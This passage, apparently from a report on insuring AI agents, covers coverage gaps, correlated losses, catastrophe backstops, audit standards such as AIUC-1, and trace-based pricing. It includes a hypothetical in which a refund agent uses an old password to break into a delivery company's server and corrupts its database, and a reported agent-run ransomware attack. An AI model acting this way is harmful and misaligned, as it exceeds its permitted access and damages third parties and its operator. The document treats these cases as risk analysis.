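Affirmative policies can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A retailer with such a policy could lose its cover when the provider replaces the model, perhaps without the retailer's knowledge. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could include any agent built on a language model.

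### Fifty-five threats and 26 kinds of insurance

To survey this market, Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find sources. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious label if they still could not agree.

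| Label | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The labels are based on insurers' public statements rather than their payouts. If a product page mentioned "hallucination", the researchers labelled that threat as affirmatively covered, even though the contract might remove most of that cover, so they call their affirmative figure an upper bound.

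The 52.7% also depends on which items the researchers chose. More than half were affirmative products, and a new product with few customers counts as much as the whole market for cyber insurance, so the figure is compatible with Aon's estimate that over 90% of insured AI risk is silent. The count of exclusions may be too low, because the researchers counted the standard American forms as excluding only the three threats their wording directly captures, while they counted one Berkley exclusion as excluding 39.

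They sort the threats into four tiers:

1. *Affirmatively insured.* Several products cover invented information, copyright infringement, data leaks and gradual loss of accuracy.
2. *Silent.* Cover depends on the wording of older policies, for example when an attacker runs up a company's AI bill.
3. *Excluded.* Some insurers refuse the risk, but others may accept it.
4. *Outside ordinary private insurance.* This tier contains the "lethal trifecta", deliberate misstatements about AI, and failures at a major model provider.

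The entries in the last tier have little in common. The trifecta is a design problem to fix before anyone buys insurance, and insurers have never covered deliberate misstatements. Leung and colleagues consider only failures at a major provider a new problem for insurance.

A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance items affirmatively cover gradual loss of accuracy, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Gradual loss of accuracy may be undercounted because it rarely makes the news, but the mismatch between the frequency of deepfake fraud and its insurance coverage is harder to dismiss.

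### An agent breaks into another firm

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent a tool that runs code. When the delivery lookup times out, the agent finds an old password, logs in to the delivery company's server to check on parcels, and corrupts the company's database. The delivery company spends $300,000 on repairs and loses $500,000 of business.

The delivery company would turn first to its own cyber insurance. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that typical policies respond to unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it. They may cover the repairs, the lost business and claims from the delivery company's customers. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* is less confident that an autonomous agent's activity would trigger existing policies. Stewarts' reading is more convincing, because such wording depends on whether something entered the victim's system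 without permission, and the agent did.

The type of cyber cover also matters. Artzt and deVadoss describe a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig believes an agent carried out from start to finish. The agent discarded the encryption key, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data. Cover for ransom payments was useless, and the loss fell under cover for destroyed data and business interruption.

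Once the delivery company's insurer has paid, it can usually pursue the retailer for the money. The retailer would then look to its own policies:

| Retailer's policy | When it might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | It covers "system failure", and the retailer's system failed | The agent did the damage on somebody else's system |
| Errors and omissions (faulty professional work) | The retailer did not take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the break-in | The agent's misbehaviour alone does not prove this |
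| General liability | The delivery company has a valid claim for a kind of harm the policy covers | AI exclusions, and corrupted data often do not count as damaged property |
| Directors and officers | Shareholders or regulators accuse the managers of mishandling the risk | Exclusions for AI or for misconduct |

The victim is therefore better placed than the operator. The errors and omissions policy also puts the retailer in an awkward position, because the finding of carelessness that makes the retailer liable may also trigger coverage.

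Many policies exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and the agent's login looks deliberate. Stewarts argues that insurers should not attribute that apparent intent to the company, because intent is a human state of mind, but courts have not yet decided whether this is right. They would probably examine what people at the retailer had told the agent to do and what they knew. If staff had seen the agent use the old password a week earlier and left it running, the insurer would have a much stronger case for refusing the claim.

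The amount an insurer pays can also depend on whether the losses count as one event or several. Suppose the agent logged in 40 times, each visit caused $20,000 of damage, and the delivery company's policy has a $25,000 deductible for each event. If every visit is a separate event, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If all 40 are one event, it pays $775,000, provided the policy's limit is high enough. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

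### What correlation does

An insurer that covers many retailers relies on their losses occurring at different times. Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. If an insurer has *n* similar policies, the losses on each have a standard deviation of σ, and the losses on any two have a correlation of ρ, then

Total variance = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent losses, ρ is zero and the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. This grows more slowly than the premiums, so large insurers can predict their claims better than small ones. With 1,000 policies and a correlation of just 0.01, the bracket equals 10.99. The standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of that, so it is about 3.3 times what it would be if the losses were independent.

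Suppose each of 1,000 retailers has a 1% chance a year of the $600,000 weekend fault. The insurer can expect to pay $6 million a year whether or not the faults are independent. The standard deviation is about $1.9 million if they are independent and about $6.3 million if the correlation between any two retailers' faults is 0.01. Correlated faults therefore require the insurer to hold more capital against a bad year, and the cost of that capital raises premiums.

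A correlation this small would be almost impossible to notice in individual retailers' records, because it only raises the chance that two particular retailers both have the fault in the same year from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,000. But it greatly limits how much an insurer can reduce its risk by selling more policies. Going from 1,000 policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation per policy by 68% if losses are independent, but by only 4% if the correlation is 0.01.

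The standard deviation is also a poor guide to how bad the worst year could be. If 300 of the retailers used the same model and a new version caused the fault in all of them, the insurer would owe $180 million, or 30 years of expected claims. Such an event is plausible because three providers supply the models behind most deployments. Trout and colleagues list other shared causes of loss, including reliance on the three companies that supply about 60% of cloud computing, a weakness in widely used agent software, and a court ruling that makes many operators liable at once.

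They also give two reasons for reassurance: each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup model from another provider. The backup helps if the main model stops responding, but not if the main model keeps running and makes bad decisions that nobody notices.

For now, insurers control accumulation risk by setting low limits and excluding failures that begin with the model provider. The exclusion removes cover for the kind of fault a retailer can do least to prevent. It also requires someone to establish whether the model or the software firm's settings caused a bad refund, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

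### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. Similarly, no insurer in the 1950s would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear power accident.

In most countries, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident, whoever was at fault, which makes insurance easier to arrange. Pump makers and reactor designers don't need their own cover, so insurers can commit all their available money to the operator's policy. The result is similar in the United States, where victims can sue suppliers but the operator's insurance pays.

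The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, now funds compensation for nuclear accidents in layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and the operators of all the country's reactors together pay about the next $13 billion. Trout and colleagues assign the third layer to the government, although the Act only commits Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

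Trout wants developers of the most advanced models to be required to insure against catastrophes. A company has little financial reason to worry about the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. The developers that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium turns a distant, uncertain cost into one they must pay now. Making the insurance compulsory also prevents adverse selection, because careful companies cannot opt out.

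The liability cap in Trout's scheme could make developers less careful. He replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a legal cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He adds that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. He offers no measurements for this, and the bankruptcy argument is weaker for Google, which could pay far more than a start-up.

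An AI accident is also hard to define. A nuclear accident happens at a licensed plant, whereas an AI catastrophe might begin when a criminal misuses a model that anyone can download. Trout suggests defining such catastrophes by their cost, the type of technical failure and what they harm, but a court would still have to identify the model involved.

AI developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. American nuclear operators have one for damage to their own plants. But raising $13 billion would take roughly $140 million for each of more than 90 reactors, compared with over $4 billion from each of the three main model providers. A single weakness could also affect several providers' models and leave all the members needing money at once, whereas an accident at one reactor rarely damages another.

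Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. They work best with a trigger that anyone can measure, such as the strength of an earthquake. Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI. The length of a provider's outage would be an unreliable trigger, because a long outage could be harmless while a fault that is hard to notice could produce thousands of claims.

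The remaining option is for the state to share the losses. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism risk, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the US government agreed to share large losses. Trout and colleagues regard this programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They prefer the nuclear scheme, under which the industry pays first and the government has earned a modest income. A backstop for AI could likewise charge developers a fee and require security measures in return.

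Some people in the AI industry already want such a backstop, but Leung and colleagues expect it only after better contracts with providers, the use of several models, and mutual pools. No AI disaster has yet forced governments to act, and without one they would have hardly any claims to base the fee on.

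## The insurer as inspector and standard-setter

An insurer with few past claims to learn from can still inspect the agents it covers, and it has reason to because it pays when they fail. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurance could reward safer AI, as fire insurance rewarded safer building in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, so all three have a commercial interest in this argument.

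### What the claim requires

Insurance can also make people less careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore asks when insurance reduces harm overall, compared with leaving companies to face only liability, competition and their own self-interest.

Suppose false refunds during delivery server failures cost the retailer an average of $12,000 a year. An extra check in the payment tool would cost $3,000 a year and reduce the losses to $1,500. The table excludes deductibles and the insurer's expenses.

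| The retailer's position | Yearly cost without the check | Yearly cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $12,000 | $4,500 |
| Insurance at the same price for every retailer | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Insurance priced on the retailer's own risk | $12,000 | $4,500 |

A flat premium removes the retailer's reason to buy the check, and an individual premium only restores the reason it had before it was insured. To make agents safer than they would be without insurance, the insurer has to correct some other problem, such as a retailer underestimating the danger, not knowing which checks work, or being too small to pay for all the harm it could cause.

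The insurer must be able to measure the risk, price it separately for each customer, and reward precautions that work. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. He expects it to help much less with small losses and with harm to a company's own customers, because those customers can already shop elsewhere if, for example, their refunds are mishandled.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the gift recipient has no valid claim over her leaked address, the retailer's liability insurer loses nothing when the agent leaks it and has little reason to ask for a safer email tool. An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm, for instance by advising the retailer to make it harder for customers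 to get compensation.

### What underwriters know now

Insurers don't yet seem to measure this risk well. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate, but only one business in five told Deloitte that its governance of autonomous agents was mature. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters may have chosen to insure better-run businesses, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. The wording may also explain some of the gap, since "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

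*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites another survey, by Accenture, in which only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models. Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, are among the most prominent academic critics of the idea that insurers will make AI safer.

They object that insurers' questionnaires miss how a safeguard works in practice. A company can truthfully report that it requires a second proof of identity at login, yet have forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. The retailer could likewise report that a person approves every refund, even if that person has only seven seconds for each.

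### Audits against a standard

AIUC wants to replace such answers with evidence. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard with more than 50 requirements for AI agents. An outside auditor examines the agent developer's evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the price and availability of AIUC's insurance depend on the audit. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Kvist, compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags.

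Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. The last column shows how each one handles an agent that invents information, such as a nonexistent refund rule.

| Standard | Issuer | Certificate | Revision | Rules on invented information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | ISO | Yes | Probably every five years | None specifically; a general duty to plan how to check the system |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | No | Every few years | Names the risk and recommends safeguards |
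| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Yes | Unknown | A general requirement to check outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Yes | Quarterly | Specific safeguards, plus outside tests that the agent must pass |

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that sets a minimum test score. Trout and colleagues compare this to checking whether a car can stop within a certain distance, rather than whether it has brakes. Their paper's lead author works for AIUC, although the paper discloses this and co-authors from elsewhere reviewed the section for fairness. The other authors include university researchers and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

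In a more independent assessment, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

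AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any bad agent they certified. This is reasonable to the extent that AIUC itself bears the losses. But a start-up is unlikely to have the funds to pay a $50 million claim, so larger insurers probably carry much of the risk and need to examine the tests themselves.

Agent developers also choose their own auditor, which may make auditors reluctant to be strict. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* now advertises the service too, so auditors can compete for customers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides what the audit covers. If the software firm certifies its refund agent with four tools and the retailer then connects a fifth, the certificate may not apply to the agent the retailer uses. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, data and model versions the auditor examined,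 and to request the latest quarterly results.

### Tests instead of past claims

Trout and colleagues propose using test results as "quasi-actuarial data", a partial substitute for a history of claims. An insurer could give the refund agent a sample of ordinary requests, hire people to attack it, and break the systems it depends on to see how it responds.

The $12,000 loss in the earlier example could come from such a test. Suppose the delivery server has a one-in-four chance each year of failing over a weekend, and 500 people would then make false claims of $120 each. With the server switched off in a sandbox, the agent pays 80% of the false claims:

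0.25 × 500 × $120 × 0.80 = $12,000 a year

With the extra check, it pays only 10%, which reduces the expected loss to $1,500. The insurer can therefore offer a discount for the check before any retailer has made a claim. But the test provides only the two percentages, so the insurer still has to estimate how often the server will fail and how many people will lie.

Simple rules can be too blunt to replace this work. For example, Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask about the "rule of two", which forbids an agent from combining all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". An insurer that strictly applied it would refuse to cover the refund agent, no matter how good its payment and email tools were.

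A test also becomes outdated when the agent changes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat tests during the policy and obtain usage data from model providers. They also want premiums to depend on how much work an agent does. If the retailer's requests doubled, its premium would rise even if its revenue stayed the same.

After a large loss, the insurer could require a technical report before paying. If the cause turned out to be a lookup tool that returned an empty result, the insurer could warn every other retailer that uses the same tool. No single retailer sees enough incidents to provide such warnings, so this may be one of the most useful services an insurer can offer.

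### Turning an agent's logs into a price

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further and calculate a price from a trace, their term for the record of what an agent did. They call this method trace-economic underwriting. The researchers work at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China.

A program sorts each step in the log into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the step on how hard it is to reverse, how far damage could spread, how uncertain the outcome is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly any harm would be the agent's doing. It multiplies the first of these scores by a weighted sum of the other four, so a step that only reads an order scores zero. The score for the whole run combines the average step score with the scores of the worst steps.

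Fixed rules convert this score, together with facts about the customer, into an expected claim. In simplified form, for a loss above the deductible:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × the smaller of (S − D) and C

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent from the log, and r is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, and C is the most the insurer will pay.

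Suppose the refund agent has to repay everyone who bought a recalled product, and p is 1%, v is 0.8 and r is 10%. If a failure costs $150,000, the deductible is $25,000 and the limit is $100,000, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $720. The premium is this amount plus a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs for four kinds of customer. A flat price for everyone using the same product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per run, while prices based on traces differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, and many would stop buying insurance.

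Most of this improvement follows from the design of the test. The rules calculate the "correct" claim in each run from the trace and the customer's details, so a price based on the same information should come close. In an expert review, 295 of 300 of these labels were accepted, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but without insurers' claims data the study could not show whether the dollar amounts are right.

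On real logs from coding agents, the trace score was only moderately good at recognising dangerous runs. Given one dangerous run and one safe run, it would rank them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 68% for a less transparent machine-learning model. The researchers also warn that the meaning of a trace varies between jobs. A coding agent that takes many risky steps may be about to break something, but a customer-service agent may fail by doing too little, so a refund agent that ignored valid claims could look very safe in its logs.

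In 1,000 real coding logs, intervening before risky steps reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This required intervening in 18.8% of runs, whereas a panel of AI reviewers had to intervene in 51.3% to achieve the same reduction. Changing the premium alone did not reduce these losses, because a premium only determines who pays for them.

The 72% is still an estimate because the rules assign the losses and the researchers assume how much loss each intervention prevents. If the interventions were human approvals and people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, the benefit would be much smaller.

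Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, such as the refund agent, because only those produce comparable histories. This excludes general-purpose agents. Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer could still lose money. With the largest charge for bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and costs in only about 80% of cases, and fewer customers bought insurance.

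### Electricity and anaesthesia

Insurers have helped make other technologies safer. In 1894, American property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards and tested equipment against them. Its mark became a practical condition for getting insurance, and building codes later required certified products.

Trout and colleagues cite a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard for it in 1996, and the national electrical code required it from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though newer wiring and appliances may explain part of the fall. Insurers no longer fund UL, so its recent record is better evidence that good standards work than that insurers are effective inspectors.

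Anaesthesia is a closer match because its recommended safety practices drew on claims data. As malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began to pool confidential records of past claims to learn what had gone wrong. They turned the lessons into recommended practices, and insurers reduced premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

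Trout and colleagues report that many people regard the claims project as a major cause of this improvement. But hospitals also introduced monitors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, safer drugs, and better training. The claims data strengthened the case for monitors, so these causes are hard to separate, and the tenfold fall cannot be credited to insurance alone.

In both cases, insurers shared what they learned. Lessons from old claims also remained useful for years, because human bodies and electrical wiring change slowly. By contrast, an old claim against a refund agent may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

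### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one, because software changes quickly and attackers adapt to defences. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts for safer software. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, checked such predictions in 2019 by interviewing nine Lloyd's underwriters and reviewing earlier studies. They found that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers had filed with US regulators did not factor in security. The underwriters gave some discounts for good security overall but could not say what any single safeguard was worth.

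Most safeguards also cost far more than the discount they earned. Competition discouraged scrutiny, because brokers sent customers to the insurers that asked the fewest questions. An agreement among insurers to be stricter might break competition law. Woods and Moore concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance at present", in a passage Schneier later quoted in his blog post *On Cybersecurity Insurance*.

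A more recent publication from the Geneva Association (2026), a think tank funded by insurers, includes a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used a large broker's American data from 2019 to 2022. Ning found that outside security scores had no meaningful effect on what companies paid for insurance. Insurers relied more on applicants' self-assessments and controlled their losses mainly by limiting cover. Ning also found no sign that companies became less secure after buying insurance.

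The Geneva Association also cites more favourable surveys. In one, 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. The survey came from Sophos, which sells security products, and higher spending doesn't prove that a company suffered fewer attacks.

Insurers have been more successful at limiting the damage after an attack, by providing lawyers and technical experts, than at preventing attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies still encourage response more than prevention. Fast help is useful if someone can stop a refund agent halfway through a weekend of bad payments, but it can't make a leaked address private again.

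Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to follow the same path. They argue that insurers will base prices on a company's revenue and industry because proper inspections are expensive and annoy customers. Lawyers may also keep the causes of an incident out of written reports that a victim could use in court, which would undermine the technical reports that Trout and colleagues want. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and visible enough to measure.

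Trout and colleagues accept much of this history but blame it on competition, and they think insurers can avoid repeating it. They want insurers to pool incident data, and they want reinsurers to insist on minimum standards. They point out that cyber insurers eventually agreed on basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login, though too late to prevent a surge in ransomware claims around 2020.

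An insurer can copy a narrow agent into a sandbox and test it directly, which it can't do with a company's whole computer network. This makes individual pricing more realistic for the refund agent than it was for cyber insurance, provided the insurer pays for the tests and repeats them whenever the agent changes. Individual pricing is less realistic for general-purpose agents.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report AI incidents and carry out audits. These requirements would also give insurers data they need. The United States did not pass a federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until two decades after California's first law on reporting data breaches.

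Many American insurers are excluding AI from their policies, which CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes as regulating "by withdrawal". An insurer that excludes a retailer's agent will not inspect it. A retailer whose agent is covered should ask what the insurer tested before taking a low premium as a sign of low risk, because the premium may reflect little more than the retailer's size.
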